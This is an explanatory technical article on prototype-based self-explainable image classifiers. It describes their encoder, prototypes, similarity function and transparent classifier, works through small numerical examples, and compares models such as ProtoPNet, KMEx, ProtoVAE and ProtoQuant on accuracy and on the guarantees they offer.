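# Prototype-based self-explainable models for image classification: the parts of the architecture and what each one does

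## How a model can classify an image by comparing it with learned examples

A prototype-based self-explainable model is a neural network that classifies images by comparing them with a small set of stored reference vectors, called prototypes. Each prototype represents a pattern that recurs in the training images, such as a way of writing the digit 7 or the head of a particular bird species. The model's answer depends on how closely the image resembles each prototype, so users can examine these similarities to see the reason for the answer. Researchers have built such networks since about 2017, and they differ considerably in how they obtain and use their prototypes.

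An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or 200 species of bird. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A score that has not yet been converted into a probability is called a logit. Training on many labelled images adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the right class tends to score higher than the others, so nobody has to write the rules for computing scores by hand.

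Most of these networks work in two stages. The first and much larger stage, the encoder, turns the image into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. ResNet34, a common network, produces 512 numbers, so every image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the embedding space or latent space. Distance in this space can reflect how similar two images look, which distance between raw pixels does badly. If a handwritten 7 is shifted a few pixels to the left, its pixels may match the original 7 less well than they match some 1. Training tends to bring images of one class together in the embedding space, so the second stage can be simple. An ordinary classifier keeps a separate list of 512 weights for each class, multiplies the image's 512 numbers by them and adds up the products.

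### Explaining a network afterwards, or building the explanation in

A person can learn very little about why the network chose one class over another from a sum of 512 unnamed products. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which comes from applying a separate method to the trained network, for example one that draws a heat map over the pixels that seem to have mattered. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that such an explanation depends on the explaining method as well as on the network. It may be easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of one classification, and possibly none of them is the real reason. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) concluded that designers in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice should use models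 that people can interpret from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

A self-explainable model follows that advice by computing its prediction from the same quantities that it shows the user as the explanation, without a second method in between. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, treat "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for the same property. They sort these networks into five families, according to whether the explanation consists of feature attributions, transparent functions, human-understandable concepts, prototypes or logical rules. Post-hoc methods have nevertheless received most of the attention because they work on already trained networks, whereas a self-explainable model has generally needed a special architecture and its own costly training run.

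### The four parts and their notation

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, reviewed the prototype-based models for images and identified four components that such models typically share: an encoder, a set of prototypes, a similarity function and a transparent classifier. The description came after the fact, and it covers models that look quite different on paper. With x for the image, the parts form one chain:

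x → z = f(x) → s(z, p_1), s(z, p_2), …, s(z, p_m) → h → one score per class

The encoder f, usually taken from an ordinary classifier, maps an image to a point z in the embedding space. The prototypes p_1 to p_m are vectors in the same space, and most models find their positions by training or clustering. The similarity function s takes z and one prototype p_j and returns a number that increases as the two get closer, such as the negative distance or the cosine of the angle between them.

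Last comes the transparent classifier h, which turns the m similarities into class scores by a calculation simple enough to follow by hand. Ji and colleagues give a weighted sum as the general form. The score of class k is then w_k1 · s(z, p_1) + … + w_km · s(z, p_m), where w_kj is the weight that prototype p_j carries for class k. (Papers do not agree on the letters. Li and colleagues, for instance, use h for everything after the encoder and s for the step that converts scores into probabilities.)

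The classifier h receives only the m similarities, so whatever the encoder has picked up about the image can affect the prediction only through the prototypes. The similarities and weights therefore fully explain the last step, but not the first, in which the encoder processes the image. The encoder is as large and opaque as in an ordinary network, and when it places an image near a prototype, the user learns that the two match but not whether colour, shape or texture made them match. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list this among the open problems in *This looks like what?*, a survey of models whose prototypes stand for parts of objects.

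### A worked example

Suppose a model has to tell handwritten 7s from 1s, and its encoder outputs only two numbers per image, so each image is a point in a two-dimensional embedding space. The model has three prototypes. Two stand for the class 7, because some people add a serif and some do not, and one stands for the class 1. The similarity between an image and a prototype is 1 divided by (1 + squared distance), which equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The classifier h adds up the similarities for each class, giving every prototype weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

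A new image comes in, and the encoder places it at (2, 1).

| Prototype | Position | Squared distance | Similarity | Adds to class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_1, a plain 7 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| p_2, a 7 with a serif | (4, 1) | 4 | 0.2 | 7 |
| p_3, a 1 | (2, 4) | 9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Class 7 gets 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and class 1 gets 0.1, so the model predicts a 7. The table is itself the explanation, because it shows that the image most resembles a plain 7 and that this resemblance contributes 0.5 of the 0.7.

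Suppose the encoder places a sloppier digit at (2.5, 2.5). Its squared distances to the two 7 prototypes and the 1 prototype are 4.5, 4.5 and 2.5, which give similarities of about 0.18, 0.18 and 0.29. The 1 is the nearest prototype, but the similarities to the two 7s add up to 0.36, so the model again predicts a 7. If h had used only the nearest prototype, the model would have predicted a 1. Both rules are easy to follow. Gautam and colleagues use the nearest prototype in their own model, while Li and colleagues normally use a sum with weights learned in training. The choice of the last step can therefore change the prediction even when the encoder and the prototypes stay the same.

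### When ordinary weights pass for prototypes

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, proved that a standard convolutional classifier already formally fits this scheme. Its encoder produces one vector for each region of the image, the network averages these vectors, and each class score is the dot product of the average with that class's list of weights. Taking the dot product for each region first and then averaging the results gives the same score. In this version, each class's list of weights is a prototype, the dot product is the similarity function, and the averaging is a transparent classifier.

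These accidental prototypes are poor because each class has only one, and it does not lie near the embeddings of that class's images. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine between each class's weights and the embeddings of that class, where 1 means the same direction, and found averages of about 0.5 on three datasets. When they instead placed prototypes at the centres of clusters of training images, the averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. A network can therefore satisfy the formula for a self-explainable model without having prototypes worth showing to a user, because the formula does not guarantee that the prototypes represent the data.

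### Whole images and parts, single predictions and whole classes

The prototypes in the worked example are image-level prototypes: the model compares each of them with one vector for the entire image. Many later models keep the encoder's output as a grid of vectors, one for each region, and compare every prototype with every vector in the grid. Each vector in the grid is called a latent patch, and a prototype compared with single latent patches is called a part prototype. A part prototype can represent a beak or a wing, whereas an image-level prototype has to represent the whole bird. In ProtoPNet, the model that introduced part prototypes, the similarity passed on to h is the largest of the values s(z_r, p_j) over all regions r. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet gave a score of 6.499 to the match between the bird's head and a prototypical head, and 4.392 to the match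 between its wing and a prototypical wing. The model then used both numbers, with their weights, to compute the score for the woodpecker class. The literature uses the word "prototype" loosely. Elhadri and colleagues, for example, reserve it for whole objects in a footnote but then, for brevity, use it for parts as well.

The woodpecker's two matches are an example of a local explanation, which explains one prediction, including where in the image each match occurred. A global explanation describes what the model has learned about a class and does not depend on a particular image. For a prototype-based model, it consists of the prototypes in some visible form. In the worked example, a user who saw p_1 and p_2 side by side would know that the model has learned two ways of writing a 7, and could ask whether it has missed a third. Gautam and colleagues say this saves work, because the user can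 examine a few representative vectors instead of the whole dataset. The vectors must first be turned into something a person can look at, and the nearest training image is the obvious candidate.

Some designs add a decoder, a network that maps the embedding space back to pixels, so the user can view a prototype directly as an image. Others add a companion encoder, a second network that learns the concepts used in the explanation, so the network that makes the prediction doesn't also have to learn them.

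### Where the idea came from

Reasoning from examples is much older than neural networks for images. Kolodner (1992), in *An introduction to case-based reasoning*, described a reasoner that solves a new problem by recalling a similar earlier situation, much as a lawyer argues from precedent. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, cited field studies in which experienced fire-service decision makers matched new situations to typical cases with known remedies. Their statistical model described each cluster of data by one real observation and a short list of its important features. People who saw these descriptions did significantly better at a task that required understanding the clusters than people who saw the lists of probabilities produced by a standard method. This is evidence that examples help, but it applies only indirectly to the networks that followed because the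 model had no deep encoder.

*Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) defines a good set of examples, or prototypes, as a small one in which as many training items as possible have a prototype of their own class nearby and as few as possible have one of another class nearby. A new item takes the class of its nearest prototype. On 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US postal codes, the method picked many more 0s than 1s as prototypes, because people write 0 in more ways. The method could not learn its own measure of distance, so the user had to supply one, which is the hard part for images.

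Li and colleagues used a neural network for this part. Their encoder compressed each 784-pixel image of a digit into 40 numbers, which the model compared with 15 prototypes of whole images that it learned during training. It classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network trained the same way. Handwritten digits are an easy test, but the result showed that using prototypes does not have to reduce accuracy. *This Looks Like That*, which Chen, Li and colleagues first posted in 2018 and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, then introduced ProtoPNet, which uses prototypes of image parts instead of whole images. ProtoPNet learned its prototypes for birds and cars from class labels alone, without anyone marking the parts.

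Elhadri and colleagues found 1,395 papers from 2019 to 2025 that cite ProtoPNet, but most only mention it or appeared outside the 17 leading venues their survey covered. They kept 53, of which 42 deal with images. The yearly number rose until 2023 and fell in the next two years. Some of the fall may be an artefact, since four of the five surveys in the collection date from 2023 and the database sometimes recorded venues wrongly, but they also think the difficulty of the open problems has slowed the field. They add that practitioners have not yet widely adopted prototype-based models.

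Some work from 2026 stretches the definitions given above. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes in advance as the axes of the embedding space and trains only the network that places images among them. Its models beat ordinary networks with the same encoder on five benchmarks of closely similar classes. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) represents each prototype as a variable-sized set of vectors instead of a single vector, because the horns and facial markings that distinguish male from female gazelles cover irregular and sometimes disconnected regions of the image.

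## What the encoder does and how it is trained

The encoder has to map images to vectors so that vectors close together probably represent the same class or, for parts, the same kind of part. Li and colleagues credit the accuracy of their digit model to a vector space that adapts during training. Designers have to decide whether the encoder returns one vector or a grid of vectors for each image, and whether its weights keep changing while the model learns its prototypes.

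### One vector or a grid of vectors

The digit model of Li and colleagues returns one vector. Its encoder has four convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters over its input and records how strongly every filter responds at every position. The filters cover 3 by 3 positions and move two positions at a time, so each layer roughly halves the height and width:

28 × 28 × 1 → 14 × 14 × 32 → 7 × 7 × 32 → 4 × 4 × 32 → 2 × 2 × 10

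The third figure is the number of filters, usually called channels. The encoder first expands the 784 pixels to 6,272 numbers, then reduces them to 40 and arranges these in a single list. A final function maps each of the 40 numbers to a value between 0 and 1, which let the designers place the 15 prototypes at random within a bounded region before training.

ProtoPNet keeps the grid that its convolutional layers produce. Chen and colleagues took these layers from a standard network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added two layers of 1 × 1 filters, which recombine the channels at each position without mixing neighbouring positions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 channels, a number they chose by cross-validation. The model thus has 49 latent patches per image, and each prototype is a vector of the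 same length as one patch. Each patch nominally stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. How far users can trust the explanations depends partly on whether the patch really describes only that square.

The same network can produce both formats. ResNet34 produces a 7 × 7 × 512 grid, and averaging its 49 vectors gives the 512 numbers that an ordinary classifier uses. Gautam and colleagues used this averaging to turn ProtoPNet into an image-level model for their model comparisons. Averaging discards location, so a model that needs to point to a beak must compare the vectors with its prototypes before averaging.

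### Training the encoder together with the prototypes

In the earlier models the encoder and the prototypes learn at the same time. Li and colleagues minimised a single cost for the whole network over 1,500 passes through the training data, without training the encoder first. ProtoPNet splits the work into three stages, and the encoder changes only in the first, where it and the prototypes together minimise

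classification error + λ1 · cluster cost + λ2 · separation cost

The cluster cost is the average, over all training images, of the smallest squared distance between any latent patch of the image and any prototype of its class. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with prototypes of other classes. Lowering the sum therefore pulls at least one patch of every woodpecker photograph towards a woodpecker prototype and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other birds. The factors λ1 and λ2 weight the two costs.

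During this stage the last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class. The encoder cannot rely on the last layer to correct a badly arranged space, so it has to arrange the space well. In the second stage, projection replaces each prototype by a real training patch, and in the third the last layer's weights adapt while everything else stands still. The order matters: if the encoder changed after projection, the training patches would move and the prototypes would no longer coincide with them. (The designers allow for repeating the cycle, but then the projection has to come round again too.)

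Joint training had mixed effects on accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six encoders on CUB-200, a standard set of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, which they cropped to the bird. With the two oldest encoders, VGG16 and VGG19, ProtoPNet was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate than its black-box counterpart. With the four ResNet and DenseNet encoders, it was between 0.3 and 3.5 points less accurate.

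Joint training also produces a very different embedding space from that of an ordinary network. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosines between ProtoPNet's prototypes and the embeddings of bird photographs, and found an average of 0.98 within a prototype's own class and 0.97 for all other images. Nearly all the prototypes and embeddings point in the same direction, and only small differences in position separate the species. When they clustered the embeddings of an ordinary ResNet34 with one prototype per class, the corresponding averages were 0.93 and 0.47. An explanation drawn from a jointly trained model is therefore weak evidence of what the ordinary network had learned.

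Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) raise a related objection in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*. If the encoder and the prototypes adapt to each other, one cannot tell whether a good result comes from well-chosen prototypes or from the encoder adapting to them. They therefore compared their prototypes only with classifiers that use the same fixed features.

### Converting a trained network without retraining it

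The alternative is to leave a trained encoder alone and fit prototypes to the space it already has. Gautam and colleagues proposed the simplest procedure of this kind, KMEx (short for K-Means Explainer). It works as follows:

1. Take a trained classifier, keep its encoder and discard its last layer.
2. Pass all training images of one class through the encoder, which gives one vector per image.
3. Group these vectors by k-means. This method starts with L provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. The L centres are the prototypes of the class.
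4. Do the same for every other class. With 200 species and 10 prototypes each, the model ends up with 2,000 prototypes.
5. To classify a new image, encode it, find the nearest of all the prototypes and return that prototype's class.

The encoder receives no further training, and the designer chooses only one new quantity, the number of prototypes per class. The model should keep its accuracy if the original training separated the classes well, because the regions around the centres will then mostly contain images of one class. In a comparison on seven datasets, KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original ResNet34's. Accuracy can depend heavily on the clustering method. When Gautam and colleagues replaced k-means with a variant that repeatedly splits the data in two, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 75.1% on handwritten digits and from 86.6% to 26.4% on a set of simple drawings.

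In the same study, ProtoPNet took between 4 and 16 times as long to train as a ResNet34 took to train and convert. On handwritten digits, the times were 3,597 and 346 seconds. Joint training can be faster. FLINT, which trains a companion encoder alongside the predictor, took 429 seconds on the same digits. Conversion saves more time when a trained network already exists, because only the clustering remains to be done.

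KMEx's designers point out that converting a classifier produces a new model. The new model shares the old one's encoder but computes its predictions from prototypes that the old one didn't have, so it does not strictly explain the old classifier's decisions. Two models with almost equal accuracy can still disagree about individual images, so a hospital that converted a network already in use would have to adopt the new model's predictions along with its explanations.

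Keeping the encoder fixed also preserves its faults. In a preliminary version of KMEx for latent patches, Gautam and colleagues found bird prototypes that showed background, a sign that the network had learned to rely on the surroundings. The conversion made this problem visible but cannot correct it.

### Which layers to read

With a fixed encoder, a designer can also choose which layers' output to use. In 2026, Boubekki and Clemmensen tested this with a ResNet34, whose layers form four blocks. They compared ordinary KMEx with two models that cluster patches, B4 and B234. B4 uses the grid from the fourth and last block. B234 combines the grids from the last three blocks by enlarging the coarser ones to a common size, rescaling the vectors from each block and joining them end to end at every position. In both models, each position votes for the class of its nearest prototype, and the model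 predicts the class with the most votes. The table gives accuracy on test images, averaged over five runs. STL-10 contains images from ten everyday classes, such as birds, cars and ships.

| Model | What it compares with the prototypes | Handwritten digits | STL-10 | CUB-200 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet34 | (no prototypes) | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx | One averaged vector | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
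| B4 | Patches from the last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| B234 | Patches from the last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | Patches, with the encoder trained jointly | 99.4% | 72.7% | 66.4% |

B4 scores 3.4 points lower than KMEx on birds. A single patch is harder to classify than a whole image because many patches show foliage or plumage that several species share. Each of these patches still gets a full vote. The earlier patch version of KMEx had a larger drop, scoring 70.0% compared with 78.4% for the whole-image version.

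Using the shallower blocks causes the much larger loss, but it makes the explanation maps sharper. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the second block of a ResNet34 has a 28 × 28 grid, so B234 can outline regions 8 pixels wide, while B4 is limited to squares 32 pixels wide. But early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures, which distinguish a wing from the sky far better than one sparrow from another. Later layers discard much of that detail and keep what helps to tell the classes apart.

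Accuracy on birds is 26 points below the plain network's, so Boubekki and Clemmensen's description of the loss of accuracy as slight is fair for digits but hardly for birds. B234 reached only 85.5% even on the bird photographs used for training, while the other models were at or near 100%, so its clusters mix species even in the training data. The rescaling may be part of the cause. The formula divides each block's vectors by their length and then by the number of channels, which is 128 in the second block and 512 in the fourth. The second block's part is therefore four times as long as the fourth's, and differences in it can count up to 16 times as much in the squared distance. A more even weighting might reduce the loss of accuracy, but the experiment did not test other weightings.

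ProtoPNet's 66.4% also needs to be interpreted carefully, because Chen and colleagues reported 79.2% with the same encoder on their cropped photographs. The table shows that a fixed encoder can match or beat joint training in one set-up, but not that it generally does.

### When the encoder is a vision transformer

The encoders described so far are all convolutional. Each layer combines neighbouring positions, so information spreads across the image gradually. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a patch token. With squares of that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. The network adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any position in the image and gathers information for the final classification.

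In each layer, self-attention replaces every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. If an image had only three patches, showing a beak, a wing and sky, and the weights for the beak's token were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, half of its new vector would come from the wing and sky after one layer. (Real networks also apply learned transformations and carry part of the old token forward.) But a part prototype needs latent patches that differ according to what is at each place.

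*ProtoPFormer* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested ProtoPNet's prototypes directly on a vision transformer, without the class token. The prototypes matched scattered fragments of the bird and often the background, and accuracy fell. *ProtoPFormer* therefore compares global prototypes with the class token and local prototypes with the patch tokens, then adds the two sets of class scores. It also uses the attention weights to estimate which patches contributed most to the class token, and on birds it keeps only the top 81 of the 196. An extra loss term penalises local prototypes whose matches spread over the image. Because the filter acts just before the last layer, background information can still mix with the rest in all the earlier layers.

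In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) objected to the global prototypes because nobody can point to the part of an image that a class token represents. Their model, ProtoViT, instead subtracts the class token from every patch token. Since the class token roughly summarises the whole image, this should leave what is distinctive about each patch. Accuracy dropped substantially when they omitted the subtraction. They concede that the patch tokens still contain information from elsewhere in the image, but note that deep convolutional networks share this problem, since their last layers can also draw on the entire image.

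Using the small transformer DeiT-Small, ProtoViT scored 85.4% on bird photographs, compared with 84.9% for ProtoPFormer and 84.3% for the plain network. The margin is weak evidence for ProtoViT's design because Ma and colleagues cropped their photographs to the bird, while Xue and colleagues, who reported the other two figures, used full photographs.

### When the encoder is a frozen foundation model

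ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT still train the transformer together with the prototypes. Much of the work from 2026 instead starts from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large, general collection of images for reuse in many tasks, and freezes it, meaning its weights no longer change. Many such models, including Meta's DINO family, learn without class labels. For example, *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* places its prototypes directly among the patch tokens of a frozen DINOv3, with no trainable layer in between. Because few gazelle photographs are available, retraining the encoder would risk fitting it to incidental details of those images.

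Features learned for general use are not always in a convenient form for one task. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) keeps DINOv2 frozen but trains a small network that converts each patch token into features for the task. The model uses no prototypes, but prototype models have the same problem. It discards the class token and averages the converted patches, so that every feature can be traced to places in the image. On birds, it beat a dense classifier on average-pooled patches by more than 10%. The paper also notes that large transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few patch tokens from uninformative areas. A prototype that matched such a token would seem to point at an irrelevant part of the image, such as empty sky. Some versions of DINOv2 have additional "register" tokens to hold this information, and the paper reports that these helped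 considerably.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) tested a frozen encoder on a larger scale, using ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and on which most earlier prototype-based models had failed. The method starts from a trained classifier, either convolutional or transformer, and keeps the encoder fixed while it learns a list of prototypes by moving each one towards the latent patches nearest to it. For transformers, it drops the class token and keeps the patch tokens.

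| Encoder | Dataset | ProtoQuant | Black-box counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CUB-200 | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB-200 | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| DeiT-Small | CUB-200 | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.1% | 80.7% |

Freezing the encoder cut the time for one pass through the bird photographs from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds and reduced accuracy by at most about 3 points. Before freezing it, however, Janusz and colleagues had fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 to classify from averaged patches instead of the class token, so the encoder had already adapted to their intended use.

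A frozen feature space can also make explanations long. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds, ProtoQuant reached 87.8% accuracy when each class could use all the prototypes, but only 67.2% when Janusz and colleagues kept the ten highest-weighted prototypes per class. The information that separates the species was spread over far more prototypes than a person would want to read through. A version that they pruned and then fine-tuned reached 86.1% with ten per class, so some training after the prototypes are in place still helps.

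A frozen encoder's performance also depends on the images it was trained on. To separate normal from abnormal tissue, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis clustered patch tokens from two copies of the same small transformer, one trained on ImageNet and the other on GastroNet-5M, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract. With the medical encoder, their prototypes came within a few AUC points of classifiers trained on the same features, and the gap was wider with the ImageNet encoder. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Whether the tokens came from the last block or the one before it made almost no difference, but B234 goes back much further in a ResNet34.

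## What makes a vector a prototype

A trained network contains thousands of vectors, and most of them mean nothing to a person. Researchers usually ask four things of a vector before they call it a prototype, although few papers list all four together:

1. It lies in the embedding space, so the model can compare it directly with an encoded image or a latent patch.
2. It represents the training data.
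3. A person can look at it, as an image or a piece of one.
4. The prediction depends on it.

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) combines two of these criteria under the name transparency. The model must use its prototypes for the prediction without a complex black box in between, and people must be able to view the prototypes as images. A model's formulas show whether its prototypes lie in the embedding space and whether the prediction uses them, but it is harder to decide whether they represent the data.

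Li and colleagues read that condition strictly. For them a prototype is very close or identical to a training image, and the whole set of prototypes represents the whole dataset. They turned this into two costs, which their digit model minimises along with its classification error:

R1 = average, over all prototypes, of the squared distance to the nearest encoded training image

R2 = average, over all encoded training images, of the squared distance to the nearest prototype

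A model can have a small R1 and a large R2, or the reverse. If all 15 prototypes sat on the same handwritten 3, R1 would be zero, but R2 would be large because most digits would have no prototype nearby. If every digit had a prototype nearby and one extra prototype lay in an empty region, R2 would be small, and the extra prototype would increase only R1.

Neither loss term depends on class, whereas Bien and Tibshirani's older criterion also penalises prototypes that lie near items of another class. Their method adds a small penalty for each prototype, usually 1 divided by the number of training items, which only breaks ties. They also selected real items as prototypes, because they thought a specialist can learn more from a few actual examples than from an optimal average. Later designers disagree about whether prototypes should be real items.

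### Class means in few-shot learning

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used the word for something simpler. They wanted a network to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples without retraining. Their prototype for class k is the mean of the encoded examples S_k of that class:

c_k = (1 / |S_k|) · Σ f(x_i), summed over the examples x_i in S_k

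The model then gives class k a probability proportional to exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²), so the class with the nearest mean is the most probable. It is trained on many small practice tasks with randomly chosen classes, so the encoder learns to place images where the mean of a few examples represents their class well. On small colour photographs from five classes not seen in training, the model classified 49.4% of images correctly with one example per class and 68.2% with five.

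These class means lie in the embedding space and determine the prediction. Each mean also represents the examples in its class, in the sense that no other point has a smaller total squared distance to them. But nothing in the training makes a mean correspond to something a person could look at, so Li and colleagues excluded such prototypes from their definition. They also objected that each class can have only one prototype. In the earlier example with two ways of writing a 7, at (1, 1) and (4, 1), the mean would be (2.5, 1), where there may be no 7.

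Snell and colleagues considered using several prototypes per class, but this would have required a separate step to divide each class's examples into groups. KMEx does this by clustering each class's embeddings from a trained classifier. With one cluster per class, its prototypes are the class means.

### Cluster cost, separation cost and projection

ProtoPNet uses the strict reading for parts of images. Let Z_i be the set of latent patches of training image i, let y_i be the image's class, and let P_k be the prototypes of class k. With n training images, the two costs that shape ProtoPNet's embedding space are:

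cluster cost = (1/n) · Σ_i min ‖z − p‖², over all z in Z_i and all p in P_(y_i)

separation cost = −(1/n) · Σ_i min ‖z − p‖², over all z in Z_i and all p outside P_(y_i)

Suppose a woodpecker photograph has only two latent patches, at (1, 0) and (3, 2). The model has woodpecker prototypes at (1, 1) and (6, 6) and a jay prototype at (3, 4). The smallest squared distance to a woodpecker prototype is 1, between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the photograph contributes 1 to the cluster cost. The smallest squared distance to the jay prototype is 4, between (3, 2) and (3, 4), so the photograph contributes −4 to the separation cost. Training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second pair apart.

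Chen and colleagues introduced the separation cost so that prototypes would capture features characteristic of one class. If a woodpecker prototype represented a feature that jays also have, jay photographs would lie close to it and the cost would rise.

The woodpecker prototype at (6, 6) has no effect on either cost for this photograph. If it is never the nearest one for any other woodpecker photograph, the cluster cost will never pull it towards the data. The cluster cost is in effect R2 restricted to the image's own class, and ProtoPNet's training has no term corresponding to R1. The classification error still moves such a prototype, but not necessarily towards a real patch.

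Projection fills this gap by force. For every prototype p_j of class k, the model searches all latent patches of all training images of that class and makes the replacement

p_j ← the patch z with the smallest ‖z − p_j‖

If the photograph above were the only woodpecker in the training set, the prototype at (6, 6) would move to (3, 2), a distance of 5. Afterwards, every prototype is the encoding of a real image region that the user can view. The search takes about as much computation as an ordinary pass over the training images.

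### What the projection theorem guarantees

Moving a prototype changes its similarity to every image, so projection could change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that rules this out for some images. ProtoPNet's similarity score for a patch at distance d from a prototype is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. Let b be a prototype before projection and a the same prototype afterwards, and let d be the distance from b to the nearest patch of the image in question. For some number δ between 0 and 1, the theorem assumes the following:

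- The model classified the image correctly before projection, and the patch nearest to each prototype stays the nearest afterwards.
- For prototypes of the correct class, ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1) · d, and d itself is at most √(1−δ).
- For prototypes of all other classes, ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ · d − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every class has the same number m′ of prototypes, and each has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

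Under these assumptions, the logit of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m′ · log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and the logit of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the two highest logits differ by at least 2Δ, the prediction therefore stays the same.

The product (1+δ)(2−δ) is close to 2 when δ is near 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 2.25 at δ = 0.5. With the ten prototypes per class that Chen and colleagues used, Δ therefore lies between 6.9 and 8.1, and the two highest logits must differ by about 13.9 to 16.2.

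A logit difference of 13.9 makes the model's first choice about a million times as probable as its second. With ten prototypes per class, the first choice needs an average advantage of about 1.4 to 1.6 per prototype. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow, a difference of 2.5. The guarantee would apply to an image if all ten pairs of prototypes differed that much. If the two species looked alike in half of their parts, the total would be about 12.5, which is too small. The guarantee therefore covers images that the model classifies with near certainty and leaves out the close calls that a user might worry about.

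The bound is also looser than necessary. A similarity falls only when the distance grows, which under the assumptions lowers the correct class's score by at most log(1+δ) per prototype. A similarity rises only when the distance shrinks, which raises another class's score by at most log(2−δ) per prototype. These changes add up to at most Δ, not 2Δ, so a gap of 6.9 to 8.1 would be enough. Even then, the top class would have to be at least a thousand times as probable as the second.

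The assumptions matter more than the size of the bound. For any δ, θ is at most about 0.2, so a prototype of a wrong class may move by no more than about a fifth of its distance to the image's nearest patch. The condition on the weights is not met at the first projection, when ProtoPNet's weights between prototypes and other classes are still −0.5. A later training step brings them close to 0.

Experiments suggest that projection often moves prototypes too far. *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tracked the accuracy of ProtoPNet and TesNet, a variant that keeps its prototypes at right angles to one another, on bird photographs throughout training. Accuracy dropped sharply at each projection. Plots of the embeddings showed large distances between the learned prototypes and the nearest training patches, as one would expect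 if the cluster cost fails to pull some prototypes close to any patch. Repeating the training cycle made the drops somewhat smaller, but the final accuracy stayed well below the level before projection. Some later designs skip projection to avoid this loss, so their prototypes no longer correspond to actual image patches.

### Free parameters and cluster centres

ProtoVAE deliberately omits projection. The ProtoVAE paper argues that the training data may contain few ideal representatives of a class, so restricting prototypes to real examples limits what the model can learn. ProtoVAE's prototypes are free parameters that training can place anywhere in the embedding space, and a decoder turns them into images for the user.

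With the same small encoder, ProtoVAE correctly classified 84.6% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten everyday classes, compared with 67.8% for ProtoPNet and 83.9% for the black-box counterpart. On handwritten digits, ProtoVAE scored 99.4% and ProtoPNet 94.7%. ProtoVAE's designers attribute ProtoPNet's lower accuracy to projection, which restricts its prototypes to training data. But ProtoPNet also reached 99.4% on digits when Boubekki and Clemmensen gave it a pretrained ResNet34, so projection alone can't explain the gap on digits. The two models also differ in their decoder and training loss.

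A free prototype that drifts far from all training images may decode into a poor picture, and the user would have no real example to look at instead. ProtoVAE reduces this risk with a variational autoencoder, whose training gathers encoded images around the prototypes of their class and makes the decoder more reliable in the space between examples.

In KMEx, each prototype is an average of real embeddings, and the user sees the training image nearest to it. The ProtoVAE paper had rated two earlier models only partly transparent because they also showed a nearby training image in place of the concept itself. Gautam and colleagues defend KMEx by arguing that k-means is unlikely to place a centre outside the data. This is plausible for compact clusters, but the user still sees a different point from the one used in the calculation. The distance between the two points would show how much this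 matters for a given prototype.

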